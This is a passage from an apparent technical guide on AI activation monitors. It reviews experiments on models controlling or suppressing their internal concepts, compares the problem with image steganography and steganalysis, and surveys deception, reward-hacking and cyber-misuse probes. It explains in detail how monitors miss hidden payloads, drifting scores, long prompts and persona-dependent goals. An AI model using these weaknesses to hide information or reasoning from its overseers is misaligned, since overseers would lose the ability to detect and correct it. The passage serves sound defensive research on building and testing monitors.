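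However, the model does need to use the instruction itself. A reader commenting on *Measuring activation control in LLMs*, the team's online summary, suggested that a model told to avoid bread may store something like "avoid bread" in a different direction from bread as a topic. A probe for the topic would then miss this information. Nobody has tested this, but designers could do so by training a probe to identify which of the two instructions the model received, using its activations on the copied sentence.

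*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (Ramnauth and Scassellati, 2026) reports results that at first appear to contradict those of Kowalski and colleagues. Ramnauth and Scassellati asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to describe, for instance, an arctic environment without mentioning a white bear. The models obeyed, but probes found much more of the forbidden concept in their activations than when the prompt didn't bring it up. The title refers to a psychological experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear found it hard not to. In the strongest form of the human effect, suppressing a thought makes it stronger than usual. The models didn't show this, since the forbidden concept was usually a little weaker than when the prompt asked for it.

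Much of the disagreement probably comes from which tokens the probes read. The probes in the white bear study seem to have read the prompt, which contains the forbidden words. In one analysis of Llama-3.1-8B, they read only the positions associated with the concept. The average probe score was 0.88 when the prompt forbade the concept and 0.07 when the prompt did not mention it. The team had excluded answers that used the forbidden words, so the 0.88 must come largely from the prompt.

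When the probes read only the final token, the largest difference was 0.28, in layer 3, and the difference shrank in deeper layers. This result is closer to what Kowalski and colleagues found while the model was writing.

A monitor that scores the prompt and the answer separately is less likely to flag a model merely for reading about a forbidden topic.

The forbidden concept slightly affected the answers, which were about 0.2 standard deviations closer in meaning to it than answers to prompts that never mentioned it. For example, a model told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

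### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In July, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which argues that models keep a small set of concepts available for report and reasoning, separate from a much larger amount of automatic processing. This explains why some concepts may be easier to control than others.

The J-lens finds these concepts by measuring what an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. For a given layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activation alters the final layer at the same token and at later ones, then averaged this effect over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J. To read an activation h, they computed J·h and passed the result through the model's usual output layer, which ranks every token in the vocabulary. The averaging picks out concepts that the model could mention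 in many situations.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply", it wrote only the numbers. The J-lens readout from its middle layers included words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", along with "halfway" and "done" as the count went on. The model had followed an instruction about its internal state while doing something else. It doesn't always succeed. When a model failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have, the word "damn" appeared in the readout.

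The J-lens also found traces of misbehaviour, listing "secretly" and "trick" in a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code. When they suppressed such readable concepts throughout a model, it still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning. This suggests that a model would have trouble planning elaborate sabotage without using concepts that a monitor can read.

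But a model may not need any reasoning to carry the one-bit decision in the running case from token 50 to token 900. The basic J-lens also covers only single-token concepts, so we shouldn't expect it to list a 32-bit access code. The lens can't read most of what a model represents.

### Control without self-knowledge

These results may not show that models look inward and adjust what they find. By the stricter standard in Song, Lederman and colleagues' *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation.

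Aoki and colleagues describe a test of whether models can accurately report their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. A model asked to write a "crazy" sentence usually reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting was. Another model could guess the temperature just as well from the same text.

Thinking about bread on request may not require introspection either. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* found the ability in 14 models, including one with only 270 million parameters, and no clear trend with size. One suggested mechanism is that the instruction marks the upcoming tokens as worth connecting to the word "bread", and attention then copies information about bread to them. An instruction not to think about bread would leave the tokens unmarked. This would explain why suppression usually doesn't push the concept's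 activation below its ordinary level, but nobody has traced the mechanism through a model.

If models can't sense their own activations, they need feedback to find a hiding place, and these experiments provided little. A whole number from 0 to 100 carries at most 6.7 bits, so 50 turns provide at most 333 bits. Specifying an arbitrary direction in 4,096 dimensions would take 4,096 bits even at one bit per dimension. A model may do better with directions it already uses, which fits the finding by Ji-An and colleagues that meaningful directions are easier to control. Operators can withhold this feedback by not showing the model the monitor's score.

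### Three routes to concealment

Information can escape a monitor through deliberate control by the model, as a side effect of training, or through design by an outsider. The last two don't require the model to have any information about its own activations.

| Route | How the hiding place arises | A check for the model's owner |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate control | The model adjusts its activations during a conversation, with its weights unchanged | Fixed-sentence sessions with real and random scores |
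| Side effect of training | An optimiser changes the weights, and the new encoding happens to escape the monitor | Retest the monitor after each round of training, on known cases of the behaviour |
| Design by an outsider | Someone chooses a code and trains the model to use it | Compare the model with an untampered original, if one exists |

Researchers have shown that fine-tuning can lower a probe's readings while the behaviour it is meant to detect continues. Training is a much more powerful search than neurofeedback, because it calculates which change to each of billions of weights would help. The weak results from neurofeedback are therefore a poor guide to what a model could hide after training that involved its monitor, which is a reason to keep monitors out of training.

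The fixed-template test in the previous section is one way to look for a code that an outsider has planned. Another is to compare the model's activations with those of the original model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training a model on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in its activations, and that simple tools can use these biases to identify the subject. Owners need the original model to do this, and knowing the subject of the training may not reveal what a particular transcript hides.

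Kowalski and colleagues followed two Olmo models through training and combined six measures of how well the models controlled their activations into a score from 0 to 1. The score rose from about 0.09–0.23 early in training to about 0.38 by the end of pre-training, and to 0.40–0.42 in the finished models. To the researchers' knowledge, no stage trained the models to control their activations. Part of the rise may reflect better instruction-following, but that would also help a model control its activations deliberately.

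### How far the results reach

Experiments with several different designs have found, reassuringly, that models generally can't push a concept far below its ordinary level. Kowalski and colleagues also found that no model could confine a concept to a layer named in the instruction, and that the models' timing was imprecise. Control was strongest in the deeper half of the network and on tokens with little content, such as punctuation. A monitor that reads several layers and many kinds of token would therefore be harder to evade than one that reads a single late layer.

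The experiments also made the task easier for the models in some ways. Models in the neurofeedback studies received a score after every turn, and models in the suppression studies received explicit instructions, which anyone reading the transcript would notice.

But all three neurofeedback studies used open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, and most of those models were far smaller. Ji-An and colleagues found more control in larger models. Kowalski and colleagues tested models of up to 744 billion parameters and found no such trend. Within most families, newer models scored lower, and Llama 3.1 8B scored highest overall. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that newer models may now control their activations in subtler ways that their measures miss.

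Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B both showed control in the fixed-sentence experiment but ranked only 23rd and 21st out of 25 on the benchmark. Olmo 3.1 32B ranked sixth on the benchmark but showed no control in that experiment. The two tests evidently measure different abilities, so a low score on one does not guarantee a low score on the other.

Kowalski and colleagues regard their figures as lower limits, because they didn't search for better prompts or train the models. They tested harmless concepts, and control over a concept like bread may not carry over to deception, which models probably represent less simply. Real monitors often need false alarm rates well below 1%, which makes a faint signal easier to miss.

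An owner can rerun the fixed-sentence test on each new model, using the monitors that will be deployed with it. The sessions with random scores are essential, because without them drift could be mistaken for control or hide it. Checking separately how the model responds to the instruction to lower the score is also useful, because a positive objective difference may come entirely from raising it. If a model learns to lower a monitor's score, the owner should give less weight to a lack of alerts from that monitor, however high its AUROC.

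## Learn from the contest between image hiding and image detection

Experiments on whether language models can evade activation monitors go back only about two years, while researchers have been hiding messages in images and detecting them for more than 25 years. Many detectors failed when the hiding methods changed, but many also failed because images without hidden messages were different outside the laboratory.

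### Bit replacement

A greyscale pixel is usually a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The simplest hiding method replaces the last binary digit of a pixel with one bit of the payload, so the brightness changes by at most one step. Nobody can see the difference, but the change can only swap values within a pair, such as 100 with 101 or 102 with 103.

Suppose a photograph with no hidden payload has 1,000 pixels with the value 100 and 600 with the value 101. An encrypted payload looks like random bits, so if it fills the whole image, about 800 pixels will have each value. Ordinary photographs rarely have such equal counts across many such pairs of values, so a warden can detect the payload by counting. If the payload fills only a fifth of the pixels, the counts move to about 960 and 640, which is much harder to notice.

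Binghamton University's *Publications*, a list from one of the leading groups in steganalysis (the detection of hidden messages), includes a reliable detector for bit replacement from 2001. By 2003 the group could also estimate the message's length.

Newer hiding methods such as OutGuess and F5 avoided the equal counts, but the group broke both in 2002 by measuring other statistics. For F5, they estimated the original image's statistics by cropping a few pixels from the edges of the suspect image and compressing it again. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so cropping shifts the blocks, and recompressing then largely restores the original statistics, which the warden could compare with those of the suspect image. Activation monitors have no equally simple way to estimate the cover, because recomputing a model's activations also recomputes any payload.

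### HUGO and the BOSS contest

By 2010, the best hiding methods scored each pixel by how suspicious a change there would be, and kept the total score of the changed pixels as low as possible. Barni and colleagues explain that changes to blue sky or water are easier to detect than changes to sand, grass or trees, so these methods put most of the hidden data in textured areas. The best-known of these methods was HUGO.

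HUGO was the target of the first international steganalysis contest, BOSS (Break Our Steganographic System), which ran in 2010 and 2011. *Breaking HUGO*, by the winners Fridrich, Kodovský and colleagues (2011), describes their work in order, including the dead ends. Their technical paper, *Steganalysis of content adaptive steganography in spatial domain*, points out that methods like HUGO had seemed hard to detect when researchers tested them with detectors trained on a single source of images.

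Another paper on the group's list from the same year is titled *On Dangers of Overtraining Steganography to an Incomplete Cover Model*. A hider who carefully preserves one set of statistics can disturb others, which gives an advantage to a warden who measures those. The same could happen to a language model trained against one probe, which is a reason to keep a different kind of monitor in reserve.

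### Detectors with tens of thousands of measurements

In 2012 the Binghamton group published the rich model, a general way to produce new measurements. It predicts each pixel from its neighbours and keeps only the error, or residual. If a pixel is 121 and the pixels on either side are 118 and 122, the prediction is their average, 120, and the residual is 1. Subtracting the prediction removes most of the picture and leaves the noise, where the payload is.

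The detector rounds each residual to a whole number from −2 to 2 and counts how often each sequence of four neighbouring residuals occurs. There are 5⁴ = 625 possible sequences, so each way of predicting pixels gives 625 measurements, and using many different ways gives tens of thousands. Barni and colleagues see this as a step towards automating steganalysis, since designers no longer had to invent a new approach for each hiding method.

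With so many measurements, a single classifier could easily memorise its training images. The group therefore trained many small classifiers, each on a random subset of the measurements, and combined their decisions. Quadratic probes have the same problem, so their designers could try this too.

### Neural detectors and ALASKA

Neural networks that learn their own measurements nearly matched rich models in 2015 and later overtook them. Barni and colleagues chart the detection error for one hiding method at a fixed payload. They attribute the improvements between 2011 and 2016 to rich models, and those in 2017 and 2018 to neural networks.

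The networks needed an unusual design. A network that recognises objects can average neighbouring values early on, because this removes noise and keeps the content. In steganalysis the evidence is in the noise, so early averaging suppresses it, as Barni and colleagues warn. A probe that averages activations over a whole response could also suppress the evidence, as the two-sign example showed.

The ALASKA contest of 2018–2019 tried to make the task more realistic. *The ALASKA Steganalysis Challenge* (Cogranne, Giboulot and Bas, 2019) analysed the effects of image size, compression quality, processing and cover mismatch. Entrants had to detect payloads hidden by several methods, and were scored on the share of payload-carrying images they missed at a false alarm rate of 5%. According to the organisers' blog, ALASKA (2019), the Binghamton team missed 43.8% with its first entry in November and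 37.5% ten days later, when no other team had got below 52%. A second ALASKA contest followed in 2020.

New hiding methods are not always harder to detect. Some recent neural networks hide a whole image inside another of the same size, which is a very large payload. *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* reports up to 84.6% accuracy at detecting such hidden images from eight simple measurements. A warden who adopts more complex detectors should keep running the simple ones.

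### Detectors tuned to one hiding method

For ALASKA, the Binghamton team considered training a separate detector for each of four hiding methods. *Modern Steganalysis*, the team's slides, notes that each detector behaves unpredictably on images made with the other three methods, so it is hard to combine their outputs into one decision. The alternative was a single detector trained on all four methods.

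*Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis* (Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne, 2024) reviews 102 papers on what happens when test images differ from training images. It treats an unfamiliar hiding method as a separate problem from an unfamiliar source of cover images. Different hiding methods shift an image's statistics in different directions, so a detector trained on one method can miss another. The problem is worse when the payload is small or the hiding method is good.

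This is likely to be a bigger problem for designers of activation monitors than for image analysts. An analyst who has the hiding program can run it on as many images as needed to produce perfectly labelled examples, but nobody has a program that reproduces whatever encoding a language model might develop during training.

Designers can partly make up for this by adding artificial payloads to saved activations. They might encode a bit in four ways: as a shift along one direction, as a faint shift spread over many directions, as the product of two signs, and as a strong signal at a single token. They could then train a monitor on three encodings and test it on the fourth, holding out each encoding in turn. A monitor that fails every time has learned only the encodings it was trained on and is unlikely to find a new one.

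Monitor designers have one advantage over designers of image detectors. People who design image hiding methods read the papers on detection and change their methods in response. A model with fixed weights does not, so its encoding should stay the same until somebody retrains or tampers with the model.

### Unfamiliar covers

In one experiment that Mallet and colleagues cite, training a detector on images from one device and testing it on images from another raised its error rate from 15% to 50%, the level of random guessing. The change of device caused this increase of 35 percentage points, not the hiding method. *Explicit Optimization of min max Steganographic Game* reports that repeated adaptation by the hider raised a neural detector's error rate by 14 points in one test and 26 in another. These are separate experiments, but they show that a change of camera can raise a detector's error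 rate at least as much as an adaptive hider can.

Mallet and colleagues explain why the damage is so large. A payload changes an image's statistics only slightly, whereas two cameras or editing programs can produce very different statistics. Two detectors may separate covers from payloads equally well on the training source, yet only one may work on another source, and nobody can tell which from their training accuracy.

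Their review recommends a measure called regret:

regret = error of a detector trained on another source − error of a detector trained on the test source

They illustrate it with these invented error rates:

| Detector trained on | Error on source X | Error on source Y |
|---|---|---|
| Source X | 20% | 38% |
| Source Y | 33% | 35% |

The 38% error rate on source Y is the highest, but the regret there is only 3 points, because a detector trained on source Y still gets 35% of its images wrong. The regret on source X is 13 points, because a detector trained there would have an error rate of 20%. A designer whose probe does badly on legal documents can make the same comparison by training a probe on legal documents. If that probe does just as badly, more training data of that kind won't help, and the designer needs a different type of monitor.

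A shift in the average score is the easiest kind of mismatch to calculate. In the previous section, the monitor's guilty and innocent scores were 3 standard deviations apart. The table shows what happens when that monitor keeps the same threshold in a second product whose transcripts all score higher or lower.

| Change in all scores | False alarm rate | Guilty transcripts caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% |
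| Up by 1 standard deviation | 9% | 95% |
| Down by 1 standard deviation | 0.04% | 37% |

The AUROC within each product is 0.98 in all three cases, so it does not reveal the problem. A separate threshold for each product would solve the problem.

Other kinds of mismatch are harder to correct. In *A Study on the Invariance in Security Whatever the Dimension of Images*, Planolles, Chaumont and Comby (2023) changed only the size of the images. They adjusted the payloads by trial until detectors trained and tested on the same size were equally accurate at every size. A detector trained on large images then lost 5 to 8 points of accuracy on the smallest ones. They tried adjusting the threshold for two of the detectors, but this did not restore the lost accuracy.

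One of their detectors, trained on images 512 pixels wide, was right about 76–77% of the time on both smaller and larger images, but it made different errors:

| Width of test images | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 256 pixels | 29% | 19% |
| 1,024 pixels | 16% | 31% |

Transcripts also vary in length, so designers should measure both error rates separately for short and long ones. In the image experiments, training on a mixture of sizes made accuracy more consistent across sizes.

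### How much of this applies to activations

Cover mismatch probably does less harm to a monitor that looks for ordinary deception. Mallet and colleagues point out that most machine learning tasks depend on meaning, which is a strong signal, whereas a steganographic payload is extremely weak. Deception that a model represents openly should be more like those tasks. But a monitor looking for a faint payload spread over thousands of tokens would be as vulnerable to mismatch as any steganalysis detector.

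The monitor's owner also has better access to training data than an image analyst does. An analyst rarely knows which camera and software produced a suspicious image, and cannot ask the suspect for more photographs from the same source. The monitor's owner can run the language model on any prompt and record as many activations as the budget allows. Mallet and colleagues call training on exactly the right source the "clairvoyant scenario" and treat it as an ideal that is only sometimes available. It is close to routine for activations, although the owner still can't be certain that the transcripts contain no payload.

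When analysts can't match the source, they have three main options: train one detector on a mixture of sources, train a separate detector for each source and choose between them, or transform the measurements so that different sources look alike. Training on a mixture performed best overall in the results that Mallet and colleagues combined. A few carefully chosen sources can work better than a huge number collected without selection.

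Separate detectors for each source do better when the list of sources is fixed, but the analyst has to guess each image's source, and wrong guesses add to the errors. An operator usually knows which product and system prompt a transcript came from, so separate probes are more attractive for language models than for images.

Analysts can also hide an extra message in the suspicious images to find out how a payload changes images from that source. Monitor designers could similarly add a weak artificial payload to activations from a new product. If the monitor's scores barely change, the monitor is unlikely to detect a real payload of that kind in that product's activations.

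The owner's disadvantage is that the covers change. A camera's photographs have much the same statistics from one year to the next, but every round of training changes a model's activations. Smaller changes could matter too, such as new software for running the model or a switch to lower-precision arithmetic. The nearest equivalent for images is a change in the software that compresses and decompresses them. Beneš, Hofer and Böhme studied the mismatch caused by this software alone in *The Effect of the JPEG Implementation on the Cover-Source Mismatch Error*, and Mallet and colleagues include it among the known causes of mismatch.

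Owners should therefore keep the labelled texts they used to build a monitor, not just the activations. When the model is updated, they can run the old texts through it to get new activations within hours. But the updated model might write differently, so they also need new transcripts from it to check the false alarm rate.

### Why benchmarks flatter detectors

*Moving Steganography and Steganalysis from the Laboratory into the Real World* (Ker, Bas and colleagues, 2013) observes that most published results, including its authors' own, apply only "in laboratory conditions". According to Planolles and colleagues, the analyst in those conditions usually knows the size of the payload and how the image was processed, including the compression settings. These assumptions are useful for testing a hiding method against a strong opponent, but they make a detector look better than it would be in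 practice.

An early example came from BOSS, where the organisers had processed all the training images with the same script, but some of the test images were JPEGs straight from a camera. Every competitor's performance dropped sharply on those images.

A benchmark can also contain accidental clues. Early in ALASKA, one entrant got a miss rate of zero without analysing the images. According to the Binghamton slides, he exploited errors in the contest website and noticed that files with a payload had different timestamps from the covers.

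Training data for activation monitors can easily contain similar clues. If designers produce deceptive transcripts by instructing the model to lie, and honest ones by leaving that instruction out, a probe may learn to detect the instruction. They can check for this by trying to predict the labels from details that should be irrelevant, such as the transcript's length, its format or the date of the run. If these predictions are better than guessing, the probe's accuracy may partly come from the same clues.

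Hiding methods can also overfit to benchmarks. *Toss that BOSSbase, Alice!* (2016) tested four modern methods on new versions of the standard image set that grew out of BOSS. It warns that methods tuned to one image source may be far from the best choice for others.

Choosing among many detectors on the same test data also risks tuning the choice to that data. The ALASKA website calculated its public scores on a random 80% of the test images, so that entrants couldn't use those scores to tune their detectors to the whole set. The team that came third in the final ranking had been fifth on the website. Designers likewise need to make the final measurement of a probe on transcripts they didn't use to choose it.

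A benchmark usually contains a much higher proportion of positive cases than the real world does. *The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels* (Steinebach, Liu and Ester, 2019) says that people share up to 100 million new images a day on social networks. Suppose 1,000 of these contain a hidden payload. If the leading ALASKA detector from November 2018 performed as well as it did in the contest, it would catch 625 of them and raise about 5 million false alarms, or 8,000 for each image it caught. An activation monitor on a popular chatbot has the same problem.

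### When each side can anticipate the other

A hider who knows which test the warden will use can choose a method that passes it, and a warden who knows which method the hider will use can choose a test suited to detecting it. The game-theoretic solution is for both sides to choose at random.

*Hide and Seek in Digital Communication* (Laszka and Szeszlér, 2015) studies a simple version of the contest between hiding and detection. Alice chooses some hiding places from a list while the warden chooses one place to inspect. If Alice has used that place, she incurs a penalty that depends on the place.

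Suppose Alice can hide a payload in either a smooth or a textured part of an image, and the warden has time to examine only one. The table gives Alice's chance of being caught.

| | Alice uses the smooth part | Alice uses the textured part |
|---|---|---|
| Warden examines the smooth part | 80% | 0% |
| Warden examines the textured part | 0% | 40% |

A warden who always examines the smooth part, where the test works better, will catch nothing once Alice finds out. Suppose instead that the warden examines the smooth part with probability q. Alice's chance of being caught is 0.8q if she hides there and 0.4(1 − q) if she uses the textured part. She will choose whichever is lower, so the warden does best by making them equal:

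0.8q = 0.4(1 − q), so q = 1/3

Alice's chance of being caught is then about 27% whichever part she uses. By the same reasoning, she should use the smooth part a third of the time. The warden spends two thirds of the inspections on the part where the test is half as good, because an informed opponent would otherwise hide there every time.

*Adaptive Steganography and Steganalysis with Fixed-Size Embedding* (Johnson, Schöttle and colleagues, 2015) analyses a richer game, in which Alice hides a fixed-length message in a binary sequence and a warden has to decide whether there is one. Mallet and colleagues describe a game in which the hider also chooses the source of the covers. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors, except that the warden wins if the detector matches the source and the hider wins otherwise. Researchers have tested this idea only in very restricted settings.

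Random inspection is useful for activation monitors that take too much compute to run everywhere. An operator might have enough compute to run an activation oracle on only one of two layers for each transcript. If the oracle would catch 80% of payloads in one layer and 40% in the other, the calculation is the same as for the image. The operator should pick the layer at random for each transcript and keep the choice secret until the transcript is finished.

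However, the argument for randomising depends on an opponent who can adapt. A model with fixed weights that always uses the harder layer won't switch, so a monitor that always reads that layer would catch 40% of payloads instead of 27%. Randomising is worth that loss if the operator doesn't know which layer the model uses, if an outsider who tampered with the model could have studied the monitor, or if training might have exposed the model to the monitor's scores. A linear probe takes little enough compute to run on both layers, so the operator needn't choose between them, provided that the threshold allows for the extra false alarms.

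An outsider who wants to misuse a model can also choose the prompts, and has a reason to pick unusual languages, formats or topics, where the monitor has seen the fewest covers and is most likely to fail. Tests drawn only from typical traffic will include few such prompts. As with the textured part of the image, rare kinds of prompt deserve a larger share of the tests than they have of the traffic.

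## Choose, test and run the monitor

Published activation monitors catch most of the kinds of misbehaviour in their training data, but several do little better than guessing when the model learned to lie from fine-tuning rather than from a prompt. If serious misbehaviour is rare, even a very accurate monitor will raise far more false alarms than true ones.

### What current monitors catch

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built the best-known deception probe, a linear probe trained on pairs of prompts that told a model to be honest or deceptive. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false alarm rate of 1%. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) found a mistake in the released code for setting the threshold. Correcting it reduced the detection rate to 73.2%.

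Cooney and colleagues then compared detectors on two kinds of lie. They produced the first by instructing the model to lie in its system prompt, and the second by fine-tuning the model to have a hidden habit, such as inventing citations, and to deny the habit when asked.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
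|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 linear probe design | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier of yes-or-no replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it passes, so guessing gives 0.5. The team had set all three thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers. If the false alarm rate stayed at 1% on the trained models, the first probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 means it caught only about 5% of the lies. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.75, so some of the signal survived, and a badly placed threshold explains part of the failure.

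A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained lies. The comparison favours this model, because the team had kept only the lies that were visible in the reasoning.

Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results with a much larger training set and probes that read several layers and many tokens. They tested eight fine-tuned models, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Their most complex probe had an AUROC above 90% on five models, 81% and 83% on two others, and 63% on the last.

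They also monitored coding agents that had secret instructions to pursue a side task. Their best AUROC on one set of scenarios was 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest text monitor that could not see the agent's reasoning. The advantage was much larger at a 1% false alarm rate, where one probe on the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the side task began than a text monitor did.

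Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating. The team found a direction associated with cheating by comparing average activations on simple synthetic code examples. Three leading open models cheated in 50–96% of their attempts at three benchmarks. The probes detected some cases that were missed by monitors that read the models' written reasoning.

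Frontier laboratories use probes mainly to detect users who want help with attacks. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the protected model, and needed almost no extra computation.

In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that Reflection AI released in November. The probe is a small recurrent network, which updates a running memory at each token. They trained it on more than a million labelled chunks, each a single request, action or explanation. It caught 93.1% of harmful chunks while flagging 5.44% of harmless sessions. A text monitor set to the same target caught 72.7%.

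The team also replayed attacks by an automated attacker. The share that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the probe still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful goals. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so an attacker that could adapt to it might do better. These results concern harmful requests from users, and Alfano and colleagues leave open how well the probe would work against a model that tries to evade it.

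### Long conversations

Probes that work on short prompts can fail badly on long ones. Kramár and colleagues hid requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts that were mostly ordinary code. Their long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
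| Attention probe, weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% |
| Probe using the highest scores anywhere (20 heads) | 9.5% | 0% | 82.1% |
| Attention probe, highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

As with a payload at a single token, averaging the scores across a long prompt nearly erases a short request, and taking the highest score produces more false alarms by chance. Averaging over windows of ten tokens and taking the highest average works much better. Training on long prompts also helped, but cost 22 times as much.

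Alfano and colleagues found that both probes and text monitors detected less as the preceding text got longer. Only 29 of their sessions had a chunk preceded by more than 128,000 tokens, and the longer sessions also had different content, so length may not be the only cause. Designers should still set thresholds on whole sessions of realistic length. Scores can drift even when the sentence stays the same, as in the neurofeedback experiments.

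### Probes that detect the instruction

Designers often produce deceptive examples by telling the model to deceive. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that its detectors had AUROCs of 0.90–1.00 on instructed deception but only 0.53–0.72 on deception that occurred without an instruction.

An overall AUROC can hide this weakness. Only 271 of the smaller model's 2,979 deceptive answers were spontaneous. If a detector scored 0.99 on the instructed answers and 0.61 on the spontaneous ones, its overall AUROC would be about 0.96.

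You can test what a probe has learned by removing the lie and keeping the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a test with inserted responses that stated no value, so none was more of a lie than another. Probes could still distinguish the instructions.

The same paper recommends scoring one fixed direction in every condition and reporting the result alongside the results of probes retrained for each condition. Retrained probes show whether the information is present. A deployed monitor normally uses one direction, so its accuracy depends on whether that direction still works in new conditions.

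Role play is another useful test, and *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) applies it to eight published linear probes. A model playing a flat-earther makes false statements that its character believes. A probe for false statements should flag them, but a probe for lying perhaps should not, so designers need to decide which kind of probe they want before they label the examples.

### Build models with a known hidden state

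When a monitor flags nothing, the model may be hiding nothing, or the monitor may be unable to detect what it hides. To tell which, designers need to test the monitor on models for which they already know what, if anything, is hidden.

To make such models, Cooney and colleagues wrote a system prompt describing a hidden habit and collected a model's answers to about 2,000 questions under that prompt. Another model made small corrections to the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the original model on the corrected answers, without the system prompt.

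They also checked whether the model used its hidden belief in new situations. One model had learned that its user was a woman and that it should deny knowing this. If it used that belief, it would choose feminine endings when translating a first-person sentence into French. On tests of this kind, models based on Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6 assumed the trained gender in an average of 60% and 78% of cases, respectively.

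Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this approach is partly circular, because proving that a model believes something is itself a form of lie detection. Designers can therefore verify only those beliefs that some method can already detect.

A failed test can be hard to interpret for the same reason. Hollinsworth and colleagues reached an AUROC of only 63% on a model that was supposed to do badly at maths on purpose and deny it. They argue that the model may not have believed its denial was false. When the conversation included an example of the deliberate failure, the AUROC rose to 93%.

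A probe can miss a hidden goal in some contexts. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to promote a fictional cloud provider only to enterprise-tier customers. When the model falsely denied this goal to those customers, their probe detected 94% of the denials at a 2% false alarm rate. When the model denied it to free-tier users, the probe detected only 2% of the denials, so an audit that posed only as free users would have missed almost all of them. The researchers suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, one that in a sense has no such goal.

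Some models give false answers that their developers did not train into them for a test. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses questions on which models developed in China often repeat official positions. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on 90 such questions, and every probe had an AUROC of at least 98% on all but the smallest model.

Payloads are easier to verify than beliefs because designers can assign them at random. For the one-bit intention, they could fine-tune a copy of the model to read a random 0 or 1 at token 50 and insert a harmless marker at token 900 if the bit is 1. They would then know the bit for every transcript and could check whether the monitor recovers it from the tokens in between.

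The access code needs a different comparison, since an honest model that read the code also has traces of it in its activations. Designers could include the same code in both groups of prompts and tell the model in only one group that it will need the code later. A monitor that separates the groups has detected more than the code's presence in the prompt. To check that it isn't just detecting the instruction, they should vary the instruction's wording and test on wordings that the probe was not trained on.

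### Compare with simpler detectors

A probe that passes these tests may be no better than a classifier that counts words. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared monitors on nine tasks and found that probes and TF-IDF classifiers, which weight words by how distinctive they are, tended to do best. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes a smaller test in which probes and simple checks of the output both detected cheating almost perfectly.

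Designers should train a text-only classifier on the same examples as the activation monitor. If the classifier can identify a payload the designers meant to hide, the test transcripts contain a visible clue, so they provide little evidence about concealment.

The model's own output probabilities are a stronger baseline. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 1,200 logic problems, each with a proposed conclusion. Half the conclusions were valid, but the model answered "yes" every time. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, so the model's activations seemed to contain much more information about validity than its answers did.

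Most of that knowledge was also in the output. Without any training, the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. The difference was always positive, so the model always answered "yes", but it was larger for valid conclusions. Moving the threshold raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores shrank from 0.076 to 0.008.

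In October, *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger advantage for activations. For each of 50 questions, the researchers subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the activation for the right answer, then averaged the differences. The resulting direction detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability the model assigned to the answer's words.

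These results are compatible because the two teams used different baselines. One was the probability of an answer's words, which depends partly on how common the wording is. The other was a yes-or-no score from asking the model to judge the answer. A probe should beat the second baseline before a designer claims that it finds concealed information. Hollinsworth and colleagues included a similar baseline, based on how readily the model admits to lying when asked. Its median AUROC over their eight fine-tuned models was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for their most complex probe.

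A probe can be useful even when the output is just as informative, because it works sooner. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that output confidence matched or beat probes at detecting factual errors in models above 410 million parameters. It still suggests using probes to flag an answer before the model writes it.

### Check what the probe itself learned

Villuri and colleagues also tested whether their probe responded to the logic or only to the plausibility of the conclusion. They trained versions of the probe on activations from prompts with the premises removed, or with premises from a different problem.

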